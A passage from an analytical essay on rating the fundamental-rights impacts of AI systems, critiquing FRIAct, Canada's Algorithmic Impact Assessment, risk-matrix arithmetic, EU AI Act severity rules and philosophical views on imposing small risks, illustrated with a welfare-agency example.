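| Rights of the elderly | 7 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 12.45 |
| Liberty and security; right to marry and found a family | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 12.1 |

Every right passes easily. After deployment, a new questionnaire section on ownership and control scores 10 and raises the QRI to 4.1, while the 80% accuracy raises the probability of occurrence to 1.5. The final scores then lie between 16.5 and 18.6. One published figure, for family and professional life, is slightly wrong. 5 × 1.5 is 7.5, not 6.75, so the final score should be 17.55 instead of 17.03, but the system still passes.

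The arithmetic is easy to follow, which helps a reader see how much depends on a few judgements. The most important is the likelihood score of 1 given to all nine rights. Cosentini and colleagues justify this score by the employee's supervision of the model. But the credit model only has to classify 80% of cases correctly in testing, so up to one decision in five could start from a wrong classification. Some of these errors would lead the bank to lend too freely and wouldn't hurt an applicant, but employees would have to catch nearly all the others for wrongful refusals to be rare. The case is fictitious, so it provides no evidence that they would, and an employee with a queue of applications may simply accept a red score.

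The effort score of 2 has a similar problem. FRIAct defines effort as what it takes to repair the harm, but the justification describes what it takes to override the decision. An employee can reverse a refusal with a few clicks, but that doesn't help an applicant who has already lost the house she wanted to buy. Human oversight also lowers the questionnaire score, the effort score and the likelihood score, so a single safeguard counts three times.

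Suppose a sceptical reviewer gives human dignity an effort of 8 and a likelihood of 5 (errors could happen regularly under certain conditions). Severity rises to 9, impact significance to 45 and the FRIAct score to 40.8. LoanLens still passes, although this score is three times the published figure. The final score also hardly distinguishes between rights, because 9.3 of dignity's published 13.5 points come from the questionnaire, which adds the same amount to every right. Whether such ratings can be averaged and multiplied at all is a separate problem.

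The choice of rights may matter even more than the scores, so a reviewer should read the list of rights first. The questionnaire lists foreigners, women and persons with disabilities as groups that biased software might harm, yet non-discrimination is not among the nine rights in the matrix. The matrix also omits private life, data protection and the right to an effective remedy, all obvious candidates for a system that reads people's financial documents and helps refuse them loans. And because the likelihood score refers to errors, the method has no obvious way to score an interference with rights that happens when the software works perfectly.

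### Canada's single level for the whole system

Canada requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support many kinds of administrative decision, and to publish the results. Officials answer a long online questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data and the decision. Some answers carry points for risk and others for mitigation, such as consulting outside groups or testing the data for bias.

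The impact questions are much like the UN's criteria. Officials rate the likely effect on people's rights and freedoms, their health and their economic interests, and state how long the effects would last and whether the department could reverse them. Unlike FRIAct's likelihood score, these questions aren't limited to errors.

The calculation has three steps:

1. The risk points add up to a raw impact score.
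2. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Below 80%, it deducts nothing.
3. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

| Share of the maximum score | Level | Typical effect of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or no impact, brief and reversible |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible |
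| 51–75% | III | High, continuing and difficult to reverse |
| 76–100% | IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible |

The level then determines what the department must do, including how much outside review it needs and how fully it must explain its decisions. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. These requirements give departments a reason to take the questionnaire seriously, and hardly any other scoring method attaches such definite consequences to its result.

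Departments also have a reason to care about the thresholds. If a system has a raw score of 58% of the maximum and the department earns 80% of the mitigation points, the score falls to 58 × 0.85 = 49.3%, which is level II. If the department earns only 79%, the score stays at 58% and the system is at level III. One answer about documentation could therefore determine whether a human has to make the final decision. Thresholds always produce some odd cases in a scoring system, but here the official who gives the answer works for the department that wants the AI system.

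It is also hard to tell from the single level what effects a system has. A level II system might have a moderate effect on everything, or a very serious effect on one right combined with a simple algorithm and good data. That may be acceptable for an official who has to choose a standard package of safeguards, but someone who wants to know how the system will affect people's rights has to go back to the individual answers, which are at least published.

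### Breaking severity into parameters

All of these methods still need somebody to decide what counts as grave. Malgieri and Santos complain that many impact assessments explain severity with synonyms such as "intensity", "gravity" and "magnitude". They want assessors to rely on what they can observe. They concentrate on severity because an assessor has to know what the event is before estimating how likely it is. They also exclude intention from severity. A hospital that publishes a patient's file by accident may deserve a smaller fine than one that sells it, but the patient loses privacy in both cases.

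The article divides the parameters into three groups. Objective parameters concern the legal rule the organisation may break, subjective ones concern how people see the breach, and the third group concerns what happens in people's lives. The table lists the parameters with the main limits acknowledged in the article.

| Parameter | What the assessor looks at | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | | |
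| Instructions in the law | Whether the law ranks the breach as serious, sets a higher fine, or creates a duty of care, for example to patients or employees | Many laws contain no ranking, and fines also serve to deter |
| Reversibility of the breach | Whether the organisation can still comply, as with a late report | Hard to separate from the reversibility of the effects |
| Duration | How long the breach lasts and how often it recurs | Some serious breaches are brief |
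| Scope | How many people and cases the breach could involve, and over what area | Hard to determine outside small, well-defined settings |
| Several breaches at once | Whether one act breaks rules that serve different purposes | Several articles may repeat the same duty |
| **Subjective** | | |
| Society's view | Research, statistics and expert opinion | Prejudice and misinformation distort opinion |
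| The group's view | What affected groups and their representatives think, especially marginalised groups | Group identities change, and group views can be biased |
| The individual's view | What people whom the system may affect think and feel | Before deployment, the assessor can only ask likely candidates |
| **Adverse effects** | | |
| Money | Lost income, the cost of a remedy, lost economic opportunities | The same loss hurts a poor person more |
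| Time | Time lost, time spent on a remedy, duration of the effects | People value their time differently |
| Scale | How many people suffer effects, including people who don't use the system | Depends heavily on the local setting |
| Reversibility of the effects | How fully, and with how much effort, people can recover | Hard to predict |
| Well-being | Physical health, mental integrity, lost life opportunities, social standing | The aspects affect one another |

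The assessor rates each parameter as low, medium or high and then considers the interference as a whole. Malgieri and Santos say this isn't a straightforward mathematical calculation. Their list uses "scale" to mean the number of people affected, while the UN Principles use it to mean gravity.

The last group in the list is the most helpful because an assessor can check it. "High gravity" is hard to check, but an assessor can find out how many weeks a benefit is stopped, how much money the recipient loses and how many phone calls it takes to get the money back. The subjective group covers effects that officials tend to overlook. For example, a home visit that an investigator considers routine may humiliate a family whose neighbours are watching.

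I find the objective group less convincing as a measure of severity.

Scoring with the objective parameters starts from a breach of a rule, so an interference that breaks no specific rule gets almost no score, however serious it is. If the agency's mass scoring complied with every article of the GDPR, there would be little for these parameters to measure. Yet software would still be going through 40,000 people's finances, and a court might still consider that disproportionate under the Charter. The objective parameters work better for comparing known breaches than for determining whether something should count as a breach.

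### What can support a rating

Different parts of a rating need different kinds of evidence. Re-examining a random sample of cases is usually the best way to estimate the probability of a failure, but a few dozen files are too few to detect rare errors reliably. If ten of the 1,000 people whom the agency investigates each year wrongly lose their benefits, a check of 100 random files has about a 35% chance of missing all ten cases, and a check of 300 has about a 3% chance. An assessor who writes "rare" because a small check found nothing should state the size of the check.

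The supplier's accuracy figure is a weaker source for the likelihood rating. It usually describes how often the software classifies test cases correctly, while the rating concerns how often a person loses something they are entitled to. Staff may catch some of the software's errors and add others of their own.

Complaints are poor evidence of how often a harm occurs, because many people never complain, but they are much better evidence of what the harm involves. Twenty complaints about stopped benefits could show how long repayment takes, which bills people miss and whether the hotline works. An assessor needs these details to rate gravity and effort.

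Case law can correct an assessor's instincts about what is serious. Malgieri and Santos cite several rulings of the EU Court of Justice on compensation under the GDPR. The Court has held that a person's fear that someone may misuse their data can count as damage, that the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, and that physical injury isn't by its nature worse than non-material damage. An assessor therefore can't dismiss an impact because it causes only distress. But these rulings concern whether a person can claim compensation, so they don't show that every such harm is severe. New uses of AI may also have no close precedent.

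The people affected know things that aren't in any file. Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles calls for meaningful consultation with groups that may be affected, and for drawing on credible experts where consultation isn't possible. The GDPR also requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned, where appropriate, during a data protection impact assessment. The agency could ask recipients, including some it has wrongly investigated, how a missed payment or an unannounced visit affected them.

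Their answers should inform the rating but not decide it. Malgieri and Santos quote two examples from the Danish Institute for Human Rights. In one, users believe that a social media platform has hidden their posts, when the posts were just unpopular. In the other, a user feels safe because a platform promises to anonymise its data, but the anonymisation is flawed and outsiders could identify her. She would report no concern in a survey, even though the problem is serious.

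Experts can fill some of these gaps, though Malgieri and Santos warn that relying on them may only shift the difficulty to someone else, and that expert authority can obscure a political choice. A simple precaution is to have two people rate each impact separately before they compare notes. If one rates a benefit stop "medium" and the other "very high", the agency should record both ratings with their reasons, and find out whether they disagree about the facts or about how much those facts matter. More evidence can resolve a disagreement about how long repayment takes, but not one about how bad it is for a family to spend three weeks without income.

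## Combining the scores: what the arithmetic allows

To decide which impacts to deal with first, assessors using many forms multiply the ratings for each one. Suppose likelihood and severity each have levels numbered 1 to 4. System A has a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3, so it scores 6. System B has a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 4, so it scores 4, and A looks like the bigger problem.

But the numbers only show the order of the levels, so the form's designer could just as well have numbered the severities 1, 2, 3 and 10. B would then score 1 × 10 = 10 against A's 6, and the ranking would reverse even though neither system had changed.

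### Ordinal and cardinal scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the operations they allow. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies his classification to risk assessment.

| Scale | What the numbers show | Example | What one may do with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Kinds of fruit | Sort |
| Ordinal | Order | School grades | Rank |
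| Interval | Order and distance | Temperature in Celsius | Also add and subtract |
| Ratio | Order, distance and ratio | Weight, probability | Also multiply and divide |

Probability is on a ratio scale, so a 20% chance is twice a 10% chance. But scoring "low" severity as 1 and "high" as 3 doesn't make high severity three times as bad. Even with exact probabilities, the ranking of two risks can therefore depend on the numbers chosen for severity. Suppose risk A has a 20% likelihood and a severity of 3, while risk B has a 10% likelihood and the top severity. If the top severity is scored as 4, A ranks higher, by 0.6 to 0.4. If it is scored as 10, B ranks higher, by 1.0 to 0.6.

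Ranks can be added instead of multiplied in one special case, when each level on both scales stands for ten times as much as the level below. The ranks are then logarithms, so adding them gives the same order as multiplying the real quantities. The car safety standard ISO 26262 adds ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, and Krisper describes its scales as logarithmic. An assessor of rights could add ranks in the same way only by showing that a "very high" harm to private life is ten times as bad as a "high" one.

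FRIAct, the Italian scoring method, averages, multiplies and adds its ratings, and the results are sometimes strange. Its severity score is the average of intensity and effort of remediation, so a catastrophic harm that is trivial to repair (10 and 2) gets the same score as a serious harm that takes substantial effort to repair (6 and 6). After deployment, the method also averages the likelihood rating with a score for the system's error rate. A system that is wrong 20% of the time gets an error score of 2, and the average treats this as equivalent to a likelihood rating of 2, which means "rare", although one error in five is not rare.

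These problems also affect the pass mark. Cosentini and colleagues give their fictitious bank a questionnaire result of 31. If a right got the maximum of 10 for both intensity and effort, and a middling 5 for likelihood, the final score would be 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 50 = 44.3. The system would pass, because the limit is 50.

### What Cox found

Engineers had these problems long before anyone applied risk matrices to rights. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that the matrices had spread widely through military and national standards, although hardly any research had tested whether they improved decisions. He found several faults in their mathematics.

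Range compression means that one cell of the matrix can contain very different risks. Suppose the welfare agency defines "medium" likelihood as 10 to 100 wrongful benefit stops a year, and "medium" severity as one to four weeks without money. Ten people who each wait a week lose ten weeks of benefits between them, and 100 people who each wait four weeks lose 400. Both cases get the same colour, so the agency cannot tell from the matrix which one to deal with first.

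A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. In an example of Cox's that Krisper retells, one fuel system leaks an ounce five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military safety standard, both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small leak counts as negligible in severity and comes out as a medium risk, while the large one comes out as high. But an ounce five times an hour adds up to 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much fuel. (The total is the right comparison only if the damage grows in proportion to the fuel. Ten pounds at once might reach a stream that single ounces never would.)

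Cox's most surprising result is that a matrix can do worse than chance. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain it using a matrix with only two levels, low and high, for both frequency and severity. A hazard that is low on both is a low risk, and a hazard that is high on one is a medium risk. In their example, frequency equals a fixed number minus severity, so more severe hazards are rarer.

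Suppose the fixed number is 0.75 and "high" starts at 0.5:

- A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15. The matrix calls it medium, and its expected harm is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.
- A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. The matrix calls it low, and its expected harm is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14.

The same happens with every such pair, because the expected harm of a medium hazard is always below 0.125 and that of a low hazard is always at least 0.125. Tossing a coin to decide which of the two to fix first would be right half the time, which is better than the matrix, since it is always wrong. The blog Eight to Late (2009) adds that a matrix can misrank hazards even when frequency and severity are unrelated, but that random choice is better only when they are negatively correlated.

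Negative correlations are common. As Vatanpour and colleagues point out, organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents, which makes those accidents rare. The welfare agency probably has the same pattern, with many needless letters and few evictions.

### How much the faults matter in practice

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on Canadian data about 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer. Range compression was large, with expected harm in the "low" band running from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But the matrix never put a real infection in a lower band than a less harmful one. Such reversals appeared only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the same pattern of severity and rarity. They concluded that organisations should keep the matrix but use it "to inform, but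 not drive" decisions.

This is a fair defence of the matrix as a rough sorting tool, but the test assumes that severity can be given a number, which is in doubt for rights. To calculate the "true" risks, the researchers gave each infection a severity between 10 and 100,000. HIV got 100,000 and cytomegalovirus, a common and usually mild infection, got 100. When these severities are multiplied by frequency, cytomegalovirus is 400 times as great a risk as HIV. If HIV had got 100 million instead, it would have been the greater risk. The severities are judgements, so the test shows only whether the matrix agrees with one set of judgements.

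Other replies to Cox propose replacing the ratings with measurements. Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices and wants engineers to replace them with ranges, probability distributions and simulation. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) keeps the matrix for public warnings but derives the warning level from probabilistic forecasts of how severe a hazard or its impact will be. Both proposals require a measurable quantity, such as wind speed or repair costs.

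Many engineers still multiply ordinal ratings. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* chooses the matrix because its data are ordinal, then describes multiplying the ratings. The publisher Wolters Kluwer criticises guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority for the same mistake, which makes a "remote" and "hazardous" event appear twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes an AI company that scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for frequency, severity and how easily people can detect or predict the hazard. The review criticises the company for not explaining how it arrives at the ratings.

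### What is different about rights

Bad arithmetic is therefore no more an objection to scoring rights than to scoring engineering hazards. The difference is that an engineer who distrusts the matrix can usually measure the quantity behind it, for example by weighing the fuel to check the ranking of the two fuel leaks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows one matrix to cover injuries, environmental damage and financial loss if an organisation can express them in common terms, such as money.

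A rating such as "high severity for private life" often doesn't correspond to a measurable quantity. Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission, in its impact assessment for the AI Act, considered it impossible to quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least in money. Mantelero writes that a sensor can measure the temperature of a room exactly, but nothing measures in that way how much a credit scoring system discriminates against a group.

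Parts of an impact can still be measured. The agency can count the weeks a family goes without benefits and the euros it loses, and it should use those figures instead of a rating wherever they are sufficient. But it can't use them to determine how bad three weeks without money is compared with having an investigator look through a family's bedroom. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed framework for assessing AI harms, uses only the order of severities. It argues that there may be no meaningful way to measure the distance between psychological, financial and physical harms, and that people who rate harms can more easily agree on an order than on amounts.

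### What an average across rights hides

Organisations like to have one score for the whole system, but averaging the scores for individual rights can hide a high score for one of them. Suppose one credit scoring system scores 2 for data protection, 2 for freedom of expression and 12 for non-discrimination, while a second scores 6 for each. The first system looks better because its average is 5.3 and the second's is 6, although its score for non-discrimination is twice as high as any of the second system's scores.

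The average also falls if the assessor adds rights that the system barely affects. Adding three rights with a score of 1 each lowers the first system's average to 3.2, though the system is no less discriminatory. An assessor who considers every right in the Charter would therefore report a lower risk than one who considers only three.

Even with a perfect cardinal scale for harm to rights, Mantelero would still object that a small effect on one right can't compensate for a large effect on another, because the law considers each right independently. In his example, a discriminatory credit scoring system doesn't become acceptable because it protects personal data well.

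Mantelero accepts that courts weigh conflicting rights against each other, but they do so after someone has assessed the impact on each right, and they need a reason why one interest should prevail. Averaging the scores trades one right against another without giving a reason. Engineers' own standards also limit how risks can be combined. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on risk assessment, which states that users of a matrix can't treat some number of low risks as equal to a medium one.

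Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment adds up points for the whole system, so the total can be low even when the risk to rights is high. In the version Mantelero examined, the questions on fundamental rights accounted for at most 20 of the 126 risk points, and data management for 44. The full 20 points are 16% of the maximum, and the lowest impact level extends to 25%. A department that gave the worst possible answers about rights would therefore stay at the lowest level unless it also scored points in other parts of the questionnaire.

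The no-compensation argument isn't enough to choose between the two credit scoring systems. If the bank can't justify the discrimination behind the score of 12, it must reject the first system, whatever its other scores. But if every impact on both lists has a justification, the bank has to compare the impacts themselves and explain its choice.

Trade-offs also remain within a single right. Mantelero's method uses words instead of numbers, but its tables still assign a severity to combinations such as medium gravity and very high effort. Whoever fills in that cell decides how much one can make up for the other. Using words at least makes it clear that this is a decision, and Mantelero asks assessors to record every choice they make in designing the tables.

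### Three rules for combining probability and severity

Article 3(2) of the AI Act leaves the "combination" of probability and severity open, and there are many formulas to choose from. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) compares an average, a formula that favours risks with high values for both, and one that gives severity extra weight, and notes that each produces different priorities. Gasiola and colleagues ask which approach suits a law about fundamental rights and compare three:

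- **Expected harm.** The assessor adds up probability times severity for all the possible harms.
- **Severity first.** The assessor sets a minimum severity and estimates probabilities only for the impacts that reach it.
- **Probability first.** The assessor sets a minimum probability and examines the severity only of the impacts that reach it.

An example from the welfare agency shows how the three rules differ. It assumes that severity can be measured on a cardinal scale from 0 to 100. Under the expected harm rule, the agency looks more closely at any impact with an expected harm of at least 2.5. Under severity first, the threshold is a severity of 50, and under probability first, it is a probability of 50%.

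| Impact within a year | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Rules that pick it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A family loses its home after a mistaken benefit stop | 2% | 90 | 1.8 | Severity first |
| A faulty update stops 100 people's benefits at once | 10% | 60 | 6 | Expected harm, severity first |
| Innocent people have to hand over their bank statements | 100% | 3 | 3 | Expected harm, probability first |

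Scoring by expected harm misses the eviction because a very severe harm can count as minimal if it is rare enough, a flaw that Gasiola and colleagues criticise. Assessing probability first misses both of the worst impacts. Assessing severity first catches both, and the agency doesn't have to estimate the probability of every minor nuisance.

Another advantage of assessing severity first is that it needs only an ordinal scale. An assessor can decide whether an impact is "at least serious" without knowing how much worse "serious" is than "moderate", and renumbering the levels doesn't change the answer. But this advantage is lost if the assessor then multiplies probability by severity and discards everything below 2.5, which would exclude the eviction again. Anyone who assesses severity first therefore needs a separate rule for grave impacts that turn out to be unlikely.

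The rule's own weakness is that it can miss small harms that add up. Gasiola and colleagues mention social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. No single post would reach the minimum severity, but a year of them might do real damage. The assessor can avoid this problem by rating the year's effect on one user as a single impact.

### Does the AI Act put severity first?

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach. Their best evidence is the ban on real-time face recognition by police, which depends on severity alone and so doesn't fit a pure expected-harm rule. They also see a sequence in the high-risk category, where legislators first listed uses with severe impacts in Annex III, and Article 6(3) then lets a provider take its system out if the risk of harm is not significant.

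Another provision, which governs how the Commission may extend Annex III, also favours their reading. It includes a presumption, which Mantelero quotes, that harm to people's health, safety or rights is not "easily corrigible or reversible". That raises the severity of an impact before anyone has estimated its probability. (Mantelero finds the presumption too rigid. If a companion robot uses discriminatory language in a classroom, he writes, a teacher can step in and put it right.)

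Other parts of the text support them less. The definition of risk in Article 3(2) includes probability and severity without giving either priority. Article 9 requires providers to estimate and evaluate risks but doesn't say which of the two to consider first. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies to a system that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Gasiola and colleagues treat likelihood here as a secondary check, but the harm must be both significant and at least reasonably likely, so checking likelihood first would give the same result.

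Article 6(3) doesn't quite fit the sequence either. Its specific exemptions mostly describe what a system does, such as performing a narrow procedural task, and a low probability of harm is only one reason such a task might be safe. The article allows no exemption for systems that profile people, so neither estimate matters for them.

The severity-first rule therefore describes well how legislators drew up the lists, and it is probably the most sensible of the three rules for a deployer. But the Act doesn't require deployers to use it, so an agency that adopts it should say so and defend the choice on its merits.

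### Choosing the definition that gives a low score

This freedom invites the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. An organisation that wants a low score can try several ways to define and combine probability and severity, then keep the one that gives the lowest score. It doesn't have to falsify anything, because each method may be reasonable on its own.

The welfare agency could do this with a single check of its records. Suppose it re-examines 100 of the 1,000 cases that investigators handled last year and finds no wrongful benefit stops. It could report the observed rate of zero as the probability, which makes the risk zero under any formula that multiplies by probability. But a check of 100 cases would have a 5% chance of finding nothing if 28 of the 1,000 cases had been wrongful stops. A cautious agency would report that there were probably no more than 28. Gasiola and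 colleagues point out that using the observed rate rewards organisations for collecting little data, since the fewer cases they check, the less likely they are to find a harm.

Krisper describes how ISO 26262 allows carmakers to define exposure to a hazard either by how often a situation occurs or by how much driving time it takes up. Switching between them can change the score entirely. Engineers are tempted to choose the definition that gives the lower score, because in a borderline case even a slightly lower score can move a component down one safety class and halve the cost of developing it.

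An assessor has more freedom when scoring rights, because they can also decide which rights to list, how to number the levels and whether to average the results. A partial remedy is to settle these definitions before anyone sees a score and to make someone other than the project's manager responsible for them. If the agency changes a definition later, it should publish the result under both versions.

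### What the ratings can still do

Ratings remain useful for tasks that depend only on order, such as choosing between options that affect the same right. Suppose the agency can buy two versions of its software with the same ratings for exposure, gravity and effort, but the probability of a mistaken benefit stop is "medium" for one and "high" for the other. The "medium" version is better for that right however anyone numbers the levels. If it were worse on gravity, the order alone wouldn't determine which version is better, and the agency would have to argue about the actual harms.

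Ratings can also help an organisation find its worst impact. Mantelero suggests plotting the level for each right on its own spoke of a radial graph, which makes a single severe impact visible when an average would hide it. This works only if "very high" means roughly the same for privacy as for non-discrimination, so the agency should describe each level with examples for both. It should also keep the rating for every right, because the highest rating alone doesn't distinguish a system with one "very high" impact from a system with five.

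The last task is to compare a system before and after a safeguard is added. If a phone call before each benefit stop lowers the probability from "high" to "medium" and leaves the other ratings alone, the agency can say that the risk has fallen, but not that it has halved, or that a safeguard that lowers a rating by two levels is twice as good as one that lowers it by one. It needs the counts of mistaken stops to make those claims. A fall from ten mistaken stops a year to four is a reduction of 60%, which the agency can weigh against the cost of the calls.

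## Deciding whether a low probability excuses a serious infringement

When a harm becomes less likely, its risk score falls, however severe it is. But the welfare agency's recipients have a right to their money, and it isn't obvious that the right counts for less because the agency will probably respect it.

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a low probability excuses a serious infringement, mostly using examples about guns, cars and poisoned rivers. Several of the problems they identified get worse when an organisation makes thousands of decisions a year.

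### How small a chance still violates a right

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a book about what a state may do to people with natural rights. Killing a neighbour plainly violates her rights, and Nozick asks "how slight a probability" of such a harm also violates them.

If any probability of a serious infringement above zero is enough to rule out an action, nobody may drive a car or switch on a toaster, because each has a tiny chance of killing someone. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. An agency couldn't check claims at all, with or without software, because every method of checking sometimes goes wrong.

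An engineer might prefer a limit on expected harm. Nozick considers a rule under which an action violates someone's rights if the probability of harm, multiplied by its size, reaches a fixed limit. That limit is hard to set. In the natural rights tradition, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit can't be higher than a penny. But a one-in-a-million chance of losing €10,000 also has an expected cost of one cent, so a limit that low would forbid almost everything again. A limit of €5 would avoid that problem, but it would also let the agency take €4 from every recipient for no reason, and the right would add nothing to the calculation.

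Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, agrees that theories of rights can't supply a limit of their own. These theories protect people against even small harms inflicted by others, so they offer no principled way to treat some harms, or some probabilities, as negligible. Nozick suspected that it might be a mistake to look for a probability cutoff at all. He thought a better theory might consider some other feature of an action, and so forbid one act while allowing another with a higher expected harm, but he knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind.

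### A right not to be put at risk

McCarthy (1997) argues in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that people have a right against every risk of harm, however small. This would forbid almost any action if rights were absolute, but he denies that they are. If a man suddenly falls ill, he may take a dose of an absent neighbour's medicine to save his life. The medicine is still hers, so he owes her compensation. He may not take it just for pleasure, or if she needs it to survive. The heavier the burden on the person who has the right, the more good the infringement must do to be justified.

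This is close to the lawyers' distinction between an interference and a violation. Driving past a pedestrian infringes her right against risk, but the benefits of driving usually justify so small a burden. McCarthy measures the burden by expected harm, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm counts as much as a certain one-unit harm. A low probability therefore reduces the burden, but the infringement still needs a justification.

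McCarthy thinks that, other things being equal, people should also seek consent before they impose a risk. This would often be too demanding, because they don't know whom they will endanger or because there are too many people to ask. The agency can't easily get consent from 40,000 recipients either, but it has their addresses, so it can at least tell them about the software and how to object.

McCarthy takes the idea of weighing the good against the burden from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who nevertheless denies that people have a right against every risk. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone by driving past them seems too trivial to infringe their rights. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) raises a related objection. If making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, then wanting toast is enough to justify infringing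 them, and rights carry very little weight. McCarthy replies that people may not take small risks to large numbers seriously enough, and that recognising the right could correct this. His view is probably more useful for a public body, because it has to give reasons for its decisions anyway, and one paragraph can justify the same small risk to thousands of people.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk can wrong someone who never comes to harm. According to Kenneth Simons's 2018 review of Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk* in the online law journal Jotwell, Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap, which takes away the option of stepping on that spot safely, even from a person who never learns of the trap. Suppose a welfare recipient is considering weekend work. Irregular earnings would move her into the group that suffers eight of the agency's ten mistaken stops,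 at about 76 times the rate for everyone else. She could still take the job, but less safely than before.

Simons doubts that lost options explain every case. If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, it may cause fatal bleeding whatever the patient does later, so no particular choice has become more dangerous. Her complaint is simply that she might die. The agency has both kinds of risk, since a faulty database update could stop people's benefits whatever they had done.

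Oberdiek also wants people who impose risks to describe them in their gravest form. A mining company should consider the danger to miners rather than the lower average danger to everyone who lives in coal country. By this standard, the agency must justify a risk of one in 250 to people with irregular earnings and can't rely on the average of one in 4,000. Simons asks how far this goes, since inattentive miners and miners in poor health face even higher risks. An assessor has to stop dividing the group somewhere, but stopping at the overall average is hard to defend when the agency already knows who is more exposed.

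### Why limits on probability are hard to apply

McCarthy tests whether people have a right only against high risks by imagining a landowner who wants to dump a poisonous chemical. He can put it in a pond, which would expose one neighbour to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, or pour it into a river, which would expose a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each.

A limit between those two figures would forbid the pond and allow the river. But the river's expected toll is one death, 100,000 times the pond's. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is about 63%. McCarthy concludes that small infringements of many people's rights can add up to a strong reason against an action, though he admits that philosophers have no settled theory of how to add them.

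A large AI system can resemble the river, since each of its many decisions may carry only a small risk.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Michael Smith, 2006) illustrates a second problem with probability limits. A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows for certain whether he is doing it on purpose. Someone who believes it is always wrong to intentionally kill an innocent person could apply that ban only if the chance that he is innocent reaches a certain limit.

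Suppose the limit is 5%, and there are two such skiers on separate slopes. Each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent:

- Shooting one skier carries a 4% chance of killing an innocent person, which is below the limit.
- Shooting the other carries the same 4% chance.
- Shooting both carries a chance of 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84% of killing at least one innocent person, which is above the limit.

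The rule allows each shot on its own but forbids the two together, even though the pair consists only of those two shots. The chance rises to 34% with ten skiers and to 98% with a hundred.

An organisation could try to avoid the contradiction by applying the limit to its whole caseload. To keep the chance of any wrongful outcome below 5% across 1,000 independent decisions, it would have to keep the chance in each decision below about 0.005%. If it then split into ten offices that each made 100 decisions and applied the 5% limit separately, the people concerned could face ten times that risk per decision merely because of the reorganisation.

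Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the limit by arguing that the ban on killing protects individual people. Each skier can object to the 4% chance that he is innocent, but nobody faces the 7.84% chance that at least one of them is, because a pair of skiers isn't a person. On this view, if each shot is permissible, taking both shots is too.

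For the welfare agency, this means adding up the risks to each person, but not across different people. Suppose the software checks every family once a month, with an independent 0.5% chance of a wrongful benefit stop each time. Each check is far below a 5% limit, but a family's chance of at least one wrongful stop over a year is 1 − 0.995¹² = 5.8%. That is above the limit, so the family can object. Scoring each check separately would leave out this yearly risk.

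The reply makes the limit consistent, but it doesn't show that the limit is strict enough. If 1,000 families each face a 4% risk, about 40 can be expected to lose their income wrongly, even though none faced a risk above 5%. The same reasoning would seem to let the landowner use the river. The agency therefore needs to justify both the highest risk to any one person in a year and the total number of people it expects to wrong, since a low value for one can't make up for a high value for the other.

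### Failures that would surprise nobody

Martin Smith's own proposal is the kind Nozick was looking for. In one of his examples, somebody picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet. He spins the six-chamber cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing her is one in 600,000. Pulling the trigger is still outrageous, and adding more revolvers wouldn't make it as harmless as making toast.

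Smith distinguishes the two cases by whether a death would need a special explanation. If the gun fired, nobody would need one, because the bullet had to be somewhere. If a toaster killed a neighbour, everyone would ask what had gone wrong, such as whether the wiring was faulty or why nobody had put out the fire. Smith proposes that people have a right against actions that would have harm as a normal result, meaning one that needs no special explanation, even when the harm is very unlikely.

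This also deals with the poisoned river case. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to die, it must be normal for at least one particular person to die, so spreading the risk across a million people doesn't make it disappear.

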